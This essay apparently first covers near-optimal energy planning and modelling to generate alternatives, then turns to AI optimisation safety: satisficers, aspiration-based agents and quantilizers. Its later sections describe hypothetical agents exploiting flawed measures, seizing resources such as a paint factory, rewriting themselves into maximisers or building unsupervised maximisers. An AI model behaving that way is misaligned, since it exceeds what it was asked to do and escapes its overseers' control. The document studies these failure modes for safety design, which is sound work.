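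Taking the overlap of simplified maps can also overstate the range of choice. Suppose the maps show only total wind capacity, and the affordable plans with 50 GW of wind back it up with gas plants when gas is cheap and batteries when gas is expensive. Both maps include 50 GW of wind, so their overlap does too, but there may be no single plan with 50 GW of wind that is affordable at both prices. Schricker and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each plan to meet the cost limits of all seven scenarios at once. This makes every search slower, and they recommend intersecting separate sets instead when there are many scenarios and only a few quantities to map.

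The overlap also shows which investments every robust plan shares. On the German site, with a regret limit of 2.5%, every such plan includes signing long-term contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. From 2030, they all include on-site renewable generation, heat storage, and electric heating and cooling. But if the site's owners accept a regret of up to 10%, they can do without on-site renewables and electric heating and cooling in 2030.

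### What the UK built

Researchers usually test whether countries follow least-cost paths by running a model on the past. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) did this for the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014. The model used historical demand and, as far as records allowed, historical costs, so wrong forecasts could explain little of the difference between its plan and what happened. Trutnevyte then used the same method to calculate the cost of the power stations the UK actually built.

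By 2014 the real system had cost 16% more than the cheapest plan at a discount rate of 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%, which gives later costs less weight. Some of the historical data were uncertain, so Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate with different costs, demand and technical data. The gap ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one. Trutnevyte's *Does cost optimisation approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2014) reported a gap of 17% for 1990 to 2010, using an earlier version of the test.

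Much of the difference came from the "dash for gas" in the 1990s, when companies in the newly privatised industry quickly built gas power stations. The model's plan had fewer of them because its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000. The plan had more coal and nuclear power instead, but the model's costs left out air pollution and the long-term storage of nuclear waste.

The companies and the regulator also had goals that the model left out. The regional electricity companies wanted to weaken the large generators, so they bought power from new gas plants that they partly owned. The regulator wanted more competition and let them pass the cost on to customers, despite evidence that the new plants could be more expensive than the old ones. After 2005, climate policy brought in renewable power that a least-cost model without such policies would not have included.

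The gap shows that the least-cost plan was a poor forecast, but not that it was bad advice, because the extra cost could have had several causes. Some of it paid for goals outside the model, such as competition and lower emissions. Some arose because planners in 1990 could not know the future, and a better choice of objective would not have avoided it. Some may have been waste, in which case the country should have followed the least-cost plan more closely. Only spending on worthwhile goals that the model left out is evidence against the model's objective, and the 9–23% figure does not separate that spending from the rest.

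Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal plans, in which the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports varied by 10 to 40 GW. In the repeated runs, the range of costs of the near-optimal plans included the real system's costs. This result may seem to support near-optimal planning more than it does, because Trutnevyte had set the slack to the largest gap between the real system and the cheapest plan. Trutnevyte says a sampled plan would match the real history only by luck, and recommends using the plans to find upper and lower limits.

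*Electricity market governance and the historical performance of electricity transitions* (Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte, 2025) extended the comparison to 31 European countries between 1990 and 2019. On average, countries that opened their electricity markets early had higher costs relative to their least-cost paths, but also lower emissions per unit of electricity and more new renewable power. Lower emissions did not always come with higher costs, however, because countries that opened their markets late and strongly supported renewables had the lowest relative costs and the lowest relative emissions. Many of them already had publicly owned low-carbon power stations, and the study does not establish what caused the pattern.

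In the most recent of these tests, Fossas-Tenas, Wen and Trutnevyte (2026) looked for evidence of how large the slack should be. Schricker and colleagues report that the study found European electricity systems deviated from the least-cost solution by more than 40% over 30 years. Modellers usually allow a slack of 2% to 20%, so a typical near-optimal set would not have contained what those countries built.

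This doesn't mean that planners should use a slack of 40%, because what countries actually paid includes the costs of mistakes and bad luck as well as what they chose to pay for. Trutnevyte's 2016 article mentions interviews in Switzerland in which stakeholders said they would accept costs 30% higher to meet goals such as energy independence, but people may accept higher costs in an interview than they would on their own electricity bills.

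### Unused equipment and the number of plans

A wide range of capacities can overstate how much choice planners have. Suppose the region in the wind and solar example could build gas turbines for 0.05 per unit, but gas is too expensive to burn. The all-wind plan costs 100, so a slack of 1% pays for 20 units of turbines that never run. The range for gas capacity is then 0 to 20 units, although wind still supplies all the electricity.

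Schricker and colleagues call this surplus capacity, meaning equipment that a plan adds without replacing any other equipment. They take the largest capacity of each technology found in the searches that only minimise capacities, and count anything above it as surplus. With a regret limit of 2.5%, surplus accounted for a large share of the ranges on the German site. Almost all of the capacity for making hydrogen on site was surplus, while the ranges for renewable power contained none.

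This method may overestimate the surplus. An oversized electric boiler can save some money when electricity is very cheap, even if the savings never repay its price. Spare equipment could also keep the site running during an outage or extreme weather, which the seven price scenarios do not cover. Schricker and colleagues therefore mark the surplus in their results instead of removing it.

The same problem may affect the figures of 47% and 68% for wind and solar. Lombardi and colleagues compared installed capacities without checking whether extra solar panels replaced anything. Some of the extra solar may replace wind and some may only add to the total capacity, so the pooled figures alone cannot show how much of the range is a real choice between technologies.

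The number of plans is an even less reliable measure. Modellers can blend any two plans in a linear model in any proportion, so a near-optimal set with more than one plan has infinitely many. Wiest and colleagues mention a study with 1,100 near-optimal pathways for the United States. Such a count depends on how often modellers run the solver, and a thousand plans that differ only in their idle equipment would give a planner almost no choice.

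A more useful test is to fix one decision and see how much freedom remains for the others. On the German site, with a regret limit of 2.5%, decisions that added surplus capacity typically left the other capacities 58% of their original range, compared with 87% for other decisions. Money spent on idle equipment is no longer available for other departures from the best plan. With a limit of 10%, the difference nearly disappeared, and the figures were 94% and 97%.

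Which differences matter also depends on who is choosing. A wind turbine above a village spoils the view even when it is idle, whereas an idle electrolyser inside a factory may concern only the people who pay for it. To decide whether two plans are really different, planners need to compare how much equipment each plan includes, how it would run and whom it would affect.

### No test of plans after construction

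No one seems to have published a test of whether plans chosen from near-optimal sets served people better, once built, than the cheapest plans would have. The studies of past power systems compare real systems with least-cost paths, but nobody had picked those systems from a near-optimal set. The studies of future systems evaluate each plan with the same kind of model that produced it.

Such a test would be difficult. Modelling to generate alternatives reached energy planning only in 2011, and power stations last for decades. A country also can't build two energy systems and compare them.

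Researchers could run a partial test on historical data by giving a model only the forecasts that planners had in 1990, then comparing its cheapest plan with one chosen from the near-optimal set by a rule fixed in advance. Pricing both plans at the costs that later occurred would show which was less affected by the forecasting errors. Trutnevyte already suggests rerunning the UK model with the costs people expected at the time. But this would not test the main reason for looking beyond cost, which is that models leave things out. Historical records include fuel prices, but not how villagers would have reacted to wind farms that were never proposed.

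## Whether alternatives bring out values the model left out

The argument for searching among slightly worse plans is older than its use in energy planning. E. Downey Brill, an engineer at the University of Illinois, made it in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). The paper criticised both least-cost models and the multi-objective models that planners had adopted to improve on them.

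### Why the best plan can look inferior

A multi-objective model has several goals, such as low cost and low emissions. Planners call a plan inferior if another plan does at least as well on every modelled goal and better on at least one. The remaining plans form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, on which doing better on one goal always means doing worse on another.

Suppose the planners on the island add emissions to their model. Wind is cheaper and cleaner than gas, so the plan with 700 GWh of wind beats every other plan on both goals, and the trade-off curve shrinks to a single point. The plan that avoids the ridge costs €6 million more and uses 200 GWh more gas power, so it now looks worse on both goals rather than on cost alone. But building on the ridge has a €10 million cost that the model leaves out, so avoiding the ridge is still better unless the extra emissions do more than €4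 million of damage.

Brill started from the fact that models of public problems leave out important goals. A plan's advantage on a missing goal can outweigh its disadvantages on the modelled ones, so the best plan may be among those the model ranks inferior. Brill concluded that planners should search the inferior plans too and let people judge what they find. Brill also thought that people might improve on the generated plans, and hoped that models would stimulate human creativity.

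Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, call for plans that do well on the modelled goals but involve different decisions. The decisions should differ because nobody knows which missing goal to aim for, and two plans that build nearly the same things will probably do about equally well on any such goal. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) notes that a goal may be missing because it is qualitative, because nobody knows about it or because the decision-makers have not revealed it.

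This is a good reason to look beyond the trade-off curve, but planners cannot infer from it how far to look. Brill claimed only that the best plan may be inferior in the model. Planners also need to decide how much worse a plan may be on each modelled goal. The plan that avoids the ridge costs 10.2% more than the cheapest plan but uses 67% more gas power, so a planner who allowed 15% extra on both cost and emissions would miss it.

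*Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking* (DeCarolis, 2011) applied the argument to energy. DeCarolis argued that generating very different plans that all perform well could challenge planners' preconceptions. Many modellers had responded to structural uncertainty by building larger and more complex models, and to parametric uncertainty by running a few detailed scenarios. In DeCarolis's view, the resulting models were often inflexible and gave little insight. Generating alternatives also covers some parametric uncertainty, because an alternative may become the cheapest plan if costs change, as the all-solar plan did in the wind-and-solar example.

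### Modelling the missing goals directly

A natural reply is that planners should add the missing values to the model. If they charged €50,000 for each GWh generated on the ridge, the solver would avoid it without any search for alternatives. Lombardi and colleagues accept that multi-objective optimisation works well when goals are few and clearly defined, and that other established methods efficiently find plans that withstand uncertain prices or weather.

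But some goals are hard to quantify. *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* gives an example from a model of US electricity and cars. Buyers may avoid electric cars because they worry about running out of charge, and modellers can represent this with a higher interest rate on the purchase. Surveys suggested rates of 20% to 50%, but in the team's earlier work even 15% had eliminated plug-in cars across a wide range of scenarios. The team settled on 10%. The results of such a model may reflect the chosen rate more than buyers' actual concerns.

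Planners can instead turn a goal into a constraint, such as a maximum number of turbines per region. Lombardi and colleagues point out that this sets a strict limit where people's views are usually vague. They add that multi-objective optimisation is not well suited to more than two or three goals. Chang and colleagues had earlier warned that computing the whole trade-off curve for many goals may be impractical, and that many of the plans on it hardly differ.

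Planners can combine the two methods. Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, propose searching for alternatives near a trade-off curve, so that planners can model the goals they know and still look for plans that serve other goals.

A trade-off curve covers only goals that someone has already named. A search for alternatives can find a plan that serves an unnamed goal, but someone still has to notice its advantage, which is hard if the results show only national totals.

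### Studies with stakeholders

Katharina Esser and colleagues tried the method with the people responsible for the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which has about 37,600 students. *Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply* (Esser, 2024) lists decision-makers' values, preferences and norms among the uncertainties the work had to deal with.

*Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, in which modellers and stakeholders defined the problem together. The stakeholders also helped supply data and check the model. They saw the cheapest plan before the group chose the slack and which quantities to vary. The modellers then showed which technologies were unavoidable and which were optional at 1% extra cost, and compared five distinct plans with the stakeholders' interests.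 The procedure ends with a decision, but the presentation does not report one.

Lombardi and Pfenninger wanted people's reactions to guide the search itself. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, tested this on a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal, with a slack of 10%. Nobody actually chose a plan in the test. Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences, which they considered plausible after interviews in Portugal:

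- low energy imports
- onshore wind farms spread across regions
- little new infrastructure
- little reliance on large projects that need central planning
- little hydrogen

They first generated 260 plans. For each preference, they took the 10% of plans that satisfied it best and drew one at random to stand for the stakeholders' favourite. A program then compared the favourites with the average plan. If a favourite had much more or much less of a technology than the average plan, the program searched for new plans with even more or even less of it.

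The search produced 270 new plans. Lombardi and Pfenninger scored every plan on all five preferences, weighted equally. About 18% of the new plans came within 25% of the best score, compared with about 1% of the original plans. The search did not produce more plans with little new infrastructure, because pushing technologies to their extremes tends to require more construction.

The same five preferences guided the search and scored its results, so the test shows that the guidance works, but not that real people would agree on a plan. Participants only have to pick favourites, not explain them, so the method could respond to a goal that they can't put into words. However, the new plans were less varied overall, so a goal that did not influence anyone's first choice may be harder to satisfy after the guided search than before it.

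### Searching for what stakeholders value

The most detailed evidence from real people comes from a second study of the Bochum campus, *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) object that searching the near-optimal set does not ensure that the plans differ in ways stakeholders care about. Modellers usually vary the amount of each technology, while stakeholders may care about noise, staffing or lorry traffic. They argue that stakeholders in the earlier campus study mainly helped to make the model realistic and did not influence how the search varied the plans.

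To remedy this, they first asked 16 people, including university managers, building staff, students, employees, energy suppliers and a climate group, what mattered to them. From the answers, they derived eleven measures, among them running costs, investment costs, land use, exposure to price changes and the number of truck deliveries. For most measures, the modellers identified the technologies that contribute most and least to it, and had the solver increase or reduce each group. With slacks from 1% to 30%, this produced 691 plans, including the cheapest one and some from an ordinary search for comparison.

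Twelve of the participants then gave a second interview about how they would trade one goal against another. Two of them answered jointly, which left eleven sets of preferences. Most participants rejected the idea that a very good result on one goal could fully make up for a very bad result on another, so Bergup and colleagues did not use a simple weighted average. They scored each plan with the formula

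V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ).

Each v is the plan's score on one measure, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight a participant gave that measure. The weights add up to 1. If γ (gamma) is 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. Bergup and colleagues used 0.2, which penalises plans with uneven scores. With two equally weighted measures, a plan that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.34 overall, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

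The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the participant. No plan was in the top 10% for all eleven participants. But every plan in anyone's top 10% used deep geothermal energy and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity, although the full set included plans without them. Participants differed mainly on whether heat pumps or biomass should supply the remaining heat.

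These results suggest that the cheapest plan did not suit the participants best, but there are reasons to be cautious about the rankings. Bergup and colleagues calculated them from the interviews, and no participant chose a plan from the list. Several of the top plans for each participant had similar scores, so a plan ranked 100th may score only slightly lower than the first. A plan's rank also depends on which other plans the search produced.

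The remedy produced a wider range of plans than the ordinary search on investment costs, staffing, technical difficulty and use of campus space, but nearly the same range on the other measures. Several participants also named technical reliability as important, but the model could not represent it. Others suggested options such as heat storage, for which the modellers had no data. The interviews therefore raised an option that no search of the existing model could have found.

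### Too many plans and a conventional slack

Hundreds of plans can overwhelm the people who have to choose among them. Bergup and colleagues report that stakeholders in the first campus study found the large set hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues, from Brill's group, had already written that a method Brill helped develop in 1978 tended to produce too many plans, most of them similar.

In *MGA* (1990), Brill, Flach and colleagues present experimental evidence that people make better decisions with a few different alternatives than with a set of similar ones. This supports offering people varied plans, but it does not show that they benefit from seeing hundreds. Lombardi and colleagues suggest interactive tools that let people filter plans with sliders or decision trees. Oskar Vågerö and colleagues tested such a tool with real stakeholders, but Bergup and colleagues note that the researchers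 chose which measures participants could use to compare plans.

Any method of shortening the list gives someone influence over the result. If modellers pick five plans out of hundreds, they may leave out the one that would have revealed a missing goal. Filters give stakeholders more control, but people can filter only by the features the tool includes.

The slack raises a similar problem, because modellers often set it by convention. Chang and colleagues, for example, used 5% and 10% in their 1981 study of wastewater treatment. In the first campus study, the slack was at least something to discuss with the stakeholders. Lombardi and colleagues recommend stating the slack openly and testing both smaller and larger values. This shows people what they would gain from each increase in cost, but it does not settle how much they should be willing to pay.

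### Plans that companies would not build

A university can order its own boilers, but in a competitive market private companies decide which power stations to build. If competition is perfect, the cheapest plan in a standard energy model is also what profit-seeking companies would build, and their revenues exactly cover their costs. This is generally not true of a near-optimal plan, so stakeholders could agree on one that no company has a reason to carry out.

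Finke and colleagues present a reply by Jonas Finke, Christoph Weber and Valentin Bertsch, who calculate the subsidy or penalty that would make such a plan profitable. Let μ (mu) be the amount by which the weighted sum that the planner minimises in MGA, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, falls for each extra unit of budget. In a linear model, the resulting plan also minimises

f(x) + (w₁/μ)z₁ + (w₂/μ)z₂ + … + (wₙ/μ)zₙ,

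where f(x) is the original cost. Each quantity now carries an extra charge of w/μ per unit, or a subsidy if its weight is negative.

Suppose a planner in the wind-and-solar example minimises wind with 1% slack, which gives 50 units of each. One more unit of budget would let the planner replace another 50 units of wind with solar, so μ is 50 and the charge on wind is 1/50, or 0.02 per unit. With the charge included, wind costs 1.02 per unit, the same as solar.

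With that charge, companies have no reason to prefer either technology, so they might build the planned mix or any other. A slightly higher charge would lead them to build only solar, and a slightly lower one only wind. A government that wants exactly 50 units of solar might do better to hold an auction for that amount. The calculation also assumes more competition than real markets have.

### Five levels of use

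Lombardi and colleagues describe five levels at which a study can use MGA, in order of increasing effort and benefit. At level 1, modellers calculate only the cheapest plan, but they state that other plans may cost nearly as little and consider how those plans might change their conclusions.

Level 2 tests any claim that a technology is indispensable. The modeller minimises that technology within the budget:

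minimise z subject to Ax ≤ b and f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f*.

If the minimum amount of the technology is zero, the model contains an affordable plan without it. If the minimum is close to the amount in the cheapest plan, the claim that the technology is necessary has more support. Maximising a technology instead tests a claim that it is unnecessary.

The island example shows how much one such run can reveal. Each figure in the table comes from a separate run and gives the smallest possible amount of one kind of power in GWh, assuming that sites away from the ridge can supply 500 GWh of wind.

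| Slack | All wind | Wind on the ridge | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (cheapest plan) | 700 | 200 | 300 |
| 5% | 602 | 102 | 300 |
| 10% | 503 | 3 | 300 |
| 20% | 307 | 0 | 300 |

The ridge supplies 200 GWh in the cheapest plan, but the island can nearly avoid using it with a slack of 10%. A modeller who ran this test would learn this even without knowing that the villagers object, but would need a reason to test the ridge separately from the other wind sites.

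Gas looks indispensable at every level of slack only because wind is limited to 700 GWh and the model includes no other source of electricity. If the planners added solar panels or a cable, the minimum amount of gas could fall to zero. The test therefore gives stronger evidence against a claim about the model than for a claim about the real world.

A modeller could also test such a claim by changing the technology's assumed price. Lombardi and colleagues consider it more intuitive to minimise the amount of the technology within a budget, because planners may have no control over prices but can decide what to build.

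At level 3, modellers report which investments every plan shares and how much freedom planners have, for example in where and when to build. At level 4, they map the near-optimal set for a few important quantities, then compare the plans on matters such as land use or fairness. At level 5, policymakers, companies and residents help direct the search and look for a plan they can agree on. Once the alternatives exist, multi-objective methods can help find those that best match people's stated preferences. Lombardi and colleagues say that tools for working with stakeholders in this way already exist, but that researchers still need to test them in more field trials with a wider range of people.

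## Satisficing and why a "good enough" threshold does not ensure moderation

Planners who set a slack accept any plan that is cheap enough. The obvious equivalent for an AI agent is a passing score, which lets the agent stop as soon as it has a plan that passes. The agent can then choose a moderate plan, but the score does not ensure that it will.

### Painting one car pink

Suppose someone asks a very capable AI agent to paint one car pink. They want it to paint the car and stop, rather than keep pursuing tiny gains in its score, for example by guarding the car against scratches forever. Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing the score to the extreme. It differs from low impact, a bounded goal and satisficing.

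A low-impact agent tries to change little else in the world while it paints the car, but it can take low impact to an extreme too. A mild optimiser would settle for a fairly low impact, whereas this agent may drive its measure of impact as close to zero as possible. If the measure has a flaw, doing so is likely to exploit it, just as the solver exploited the mistyped cable price.

A bounded goal limits how much an agent can gain. If one pink car earns the full score, the agent has no reason to paint every car in the world, but it may still go to extreme lengths to make sure that one car is pink.

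A satisficer, as Herbert Simon described in 1956, looks through the alternatives until it finds one that reaches a set level, and takes it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) discusses learning agents that satisfice by trying unfamiliar actions until they know one that reaches the level, then sticking with it. People satisfice partly because searching takes time and effort. An agent that can compare millions of plans in a second has less need to stop early, so its moderation depends almost entirely on the rule it follows.

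### A capped score

Suppose the agent's utility (its score for an outcome) is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that at least one car is pink. An agent that maximises expected utility will prefer a plan with a 0.9999 probability of making a car pink to one with a 0.999 probability, although neither plan can produce a utility above 1.

Say that painting the car succeeds with probability 0.99, and that each further precaution, such as a spare tin of paint or a camera to check the result, halves the remaining chance of failure. After n precautions the probability of success is

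1 − 0.01 × (½)ⁿ.

Ten precautions bring the score to about 0.99999. The score never reaches 1, so another precaution always raises it. If every precaution uses some energy, the agent will use all the energy it can get.

The designers could penalise the agent for each precaution. With a penalty of 0.001, it would stop after three, because the fourth adds only about 0.0006. But this works only for things the designers remembered to penalise. If a camera invades the neighbours' privacy and there is no penalty for that, the agent has no reason to hold back on that account. The set of penalties is itself a proxy objective, and it can have hidden harms like any other.

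### A passing score

The designers could instead let the agent carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success. The table shows which of three plans would pass this threshold and a stricter one.

| Plan | Chance of success | Passes at 0.95 | Passes at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car | 0.97 | yes | no |
| Paint it and check it the next day | 0.995 | yes | no |
| Seize the paint factory and lock the car in a vault | 0.99999999 | yes | yes |

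With a threshold of 0.95, the agent may paint the car, which an agent that maximises the probability would never do while a better plan was available. But the threshold also permits the vault. Raising the threshold makes this problem worse because it rules out the mild plans first. If the task is impossible, only an exploit can meet the threshold.

The threshold therefore does not determine which of the passing plans the agent chooses. Under Simon's rule, the agent takes the first one it finds. It will probably stop at an ordinary plan if it starts with ordinary plans, but it will stop at the vault if its search begins with a solver that returns the best-scoring plan. A quantilizer does not leave the choice open in this way, because it selects a plan by random draw.

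*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, mentions satisficers and quantilizers as ways to limit how hard an agent optimises. The hope is that ways of cheating are harder to find than the behaviour the designers wanted. According to the report, these methods would probably not be worth the large loss in performance that comes from restricting the agent's planning everywhere. Designers can reduce that loss by raising a satisficer's threshold, but this rules out some of the mild plans.

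### Replacement by a maximiser

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build other agents, raises a further problem. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a satisficer that values paperclips and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, since the expected number is then 9. Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality, in which U is utility and E is its expected value:

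E(U if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U if an agent satisfices U).

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so on average it cannot do better than a maximiser. Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser.

A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. If rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simplest satisfactory action. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

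The inequality supports a weaker claim than the post's title. It shows that a satisficer can accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. As one reader pointed out, a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. But it also has no reason to avoid changing, so its designers cannot rely on it to remain a satisficer.

In some situations, a satisficer does have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. A commenter called BruceyB imagined a satisficer on a game show with a target of 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5 on average, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect 9 on average, so the satisficer can meet its target by becoming a maximiser before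 the toss.

Other readers replied that if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, she does not need to rewrite herself. She can decide to refuse the first prize, and she then acts exactly as a maximiser would.

A satisficer can also build a maximiser to do the work, without changing itself. One commenter warned that the satisficer might then be content and stop, while the maximiser carried on unsupervised. The same concern applies to smaller steps in an agent's reasoning. At many points, the top-ranked option is as easy to take as any other good one, and a "good enough" threshold gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

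Another reader objected that Armstrong's utility function left out the agent's satisfaction. The reader argued that if utility stops rising once the agent expects 9 paperclips, the agent gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser of a bounded utility function. The reader also proposed a target range, where the agent scores 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many.

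### The near-optimal set as a threshold

The near-optimal set in energy planning is a satisficing rule whose threshold, the least cost plus the slack, depends on the optimum.

The near-optimal set can include a plan with less wind power on the ridge, but it always includes the cheapest plan, even when that plan exploits a flaw in the model, so being in the set is no evidence that a plan is moderate. Modelling to generate alternatives does not ensure moderation either, because most of its methods push some other objective as far as the budget allows.

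Tying the threshold to the optimum adds another weakness that a fixed threshold lacks. When someone mistypes the cable's price, the least cost falls to €8 million and a 10% slack allows only €8.8 million. Every plan within that budget buys at least 980 of its 1,000 GWh through the cable. A fixed budget of €65 million would still have allowed the all-cable plan, but it would also have allowed the plan that avoids the ridge.

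Replacement is a problem only for agents. A power plan is a list of quantities, and it cannot rewrite the solver that produced it.

### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project that develops AI agents with two-sided targets, which it calls aspirations. Overshooting a target counts as a failure, just as falling short does, because more of the measured quantity may not be better. In the project's example, an AI system that manages the climate would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's economic output, instead of maximising some function of temperature and income.

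*Aspiration-based designs 2* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) explains the basic algorithm with a shopping trip. An agent has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs. It can stay at home, walk and be sure of getting there, or take public transport and have a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes.

| Option | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Value closest to 2.5 |
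|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It works out the range of averages it could still achieve after each option.
2. For each option, it finds the value in that range closest to its target.
3. It picks one option whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
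5. It acts, sees where it ends up, and sets a new target at the same relative position in its new range.

If the agent picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability (2.5 − 0) ÷ (3 − 0) = 5/6 and then buys one pack, which gives 2.5 apples on average. If it picks public transport instead, it always goes that way, because that option can meet the target exactly. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the agent arrives in time, its new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. It arrives in time with probability 2/3, so it again gets 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples on average.

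Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the average equals the target if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly and the target lies within its initial range. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Step 4 is constructed to give the right average, and step 5 preserves it because the rescaling is linear.

Meeting a target on average does not guarantee moderate behaviour. They show this with a cruder method that also satisfies the goal. The agent finds the plan that raises the measured quantity most and the plan that lowers it most, then chooses between them with a weighted coin toss. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Their own algorithm uses intermediate actions where it can. But if the agent takes an option whose range doesn't include the target, it behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser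 from then on. For example, when it walks to the market, the range starts at 3 apples, which is above the target, so it buys as few as it can.

Much of the safety therefore has to come from step 3, where the proof leaves the agent free to choose. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) suggests criteria such as staying close to what people usually do, or avoiding situations where the agent could make events very unpredictable. It advises keeping some randomness rather than fully minimising any such measure.

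Finding good criteria is hard. In one of the group's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can collect at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep the agent's targets away from the extremes made it collect six on each of the first two days. Another, meant to avoid extreme daily amounts, made it wait until the fifth day and then hurry.

### What the tests covered

Dima and colleagues extend the algorithm to several measured quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. They prove that the expected totals stay within the permitted set if the goal is achievable and the agent's model is correct. Their numerical tests measured computing effort, not whether the agents behaved more safely. Before it starts, the agent needs to find a few reference plans that surround its target. In random environments with ten steps and up to eight quantities, finding them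 took, on average, fewer trials than twice the number of quantities plus one.

Agents that have to learn the effects of their actions did less well. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) report promising results on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Their algorithms fell short in more complex settings, and one did poorly even at crossing an empty grid. An agent with a target has to know how much each action will yield, whereas a maximiser's estimates can be far off as long as they rank the best action first. Heitzig later turned to agents that plan with a model of the world they already have.

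### Whether a target closes the gaps

A two-sided target can remove the incentive to keep raising the probability of success. If the agent must succeed with a probability between 0.95 and 0.98, the vault, at 0.99999999, misses the target. The upper limit is essential, because the vault satisfies a goal of "at least α", where α is below 1 and the range extends to 1. Dima and colleagues also describe goals of this form, and they acknowledge that for a single quantity the agent then starts out as a form of satisficer. But their algorithm can narrow the range as the task proceeds, so it avoids maximising more often than a plain satisficer would.

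Even a strict upper limit applies only to the average. Suppose the target is exactly 0.96. The agent could simply paint the car with a probability of about 0.99, or carry out the vault plan with a probability of 0.96, and in either case do nothing the rest of the time. Both options meet the target, so only the criteria in step 3 can distinguish them. Both also require the agent to sometimes leave the car unpainted on purpose.

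Replacing itself with a maximiser becomes less attractive to the agent, because a maximiser of the same quantity would overshoot the target. But the agent could still build a maximiser of something else that helps it hit the target, such as the precision of its measurements. *Aspiration-based designs 1* (2024), the project's introduction, acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might cause others to maximise, but says that a rule against this is outside the project's scope. It also assumes that programmers write the decision rule instead of letting it emerge from training, which excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network.

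Heitzig's more recent work gives the agent an objective function again. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of how able people are to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent maximises it softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the best one. A parameter β sets how strongly it favours them, and an infinite β would make it an ordinary maximiser. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of the proposal, gives the risks of over-optimisation as a reason to keep β finite. Heitzig and Potham leave experimental tests to a companion paper.

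## Quantilizers and what they guarantee

An agent that only needs a passing score could choose any plan that passes. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, chooses among these plans by a weighted random draw. Taylor also proved a limit on how much more harm such an agent can cause than ordinary actions do.

### How a quantilizer chooses

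A quantilizer needs a score, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution is a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust to be fairly safe. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The agent then does three things:

1. It ranks the actions by expected score.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed make up a share q of the base distribution.
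3. It picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Write D(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Every action above the cut-off has

Q(a) = D(a) ÷ q,

and every action below it has a probability of zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. Suppose q is 0.1, the best action has a base probability of 0.05 and the next best has 0.15. The quantilizer takes the best action with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 and the next best the other half of the time.

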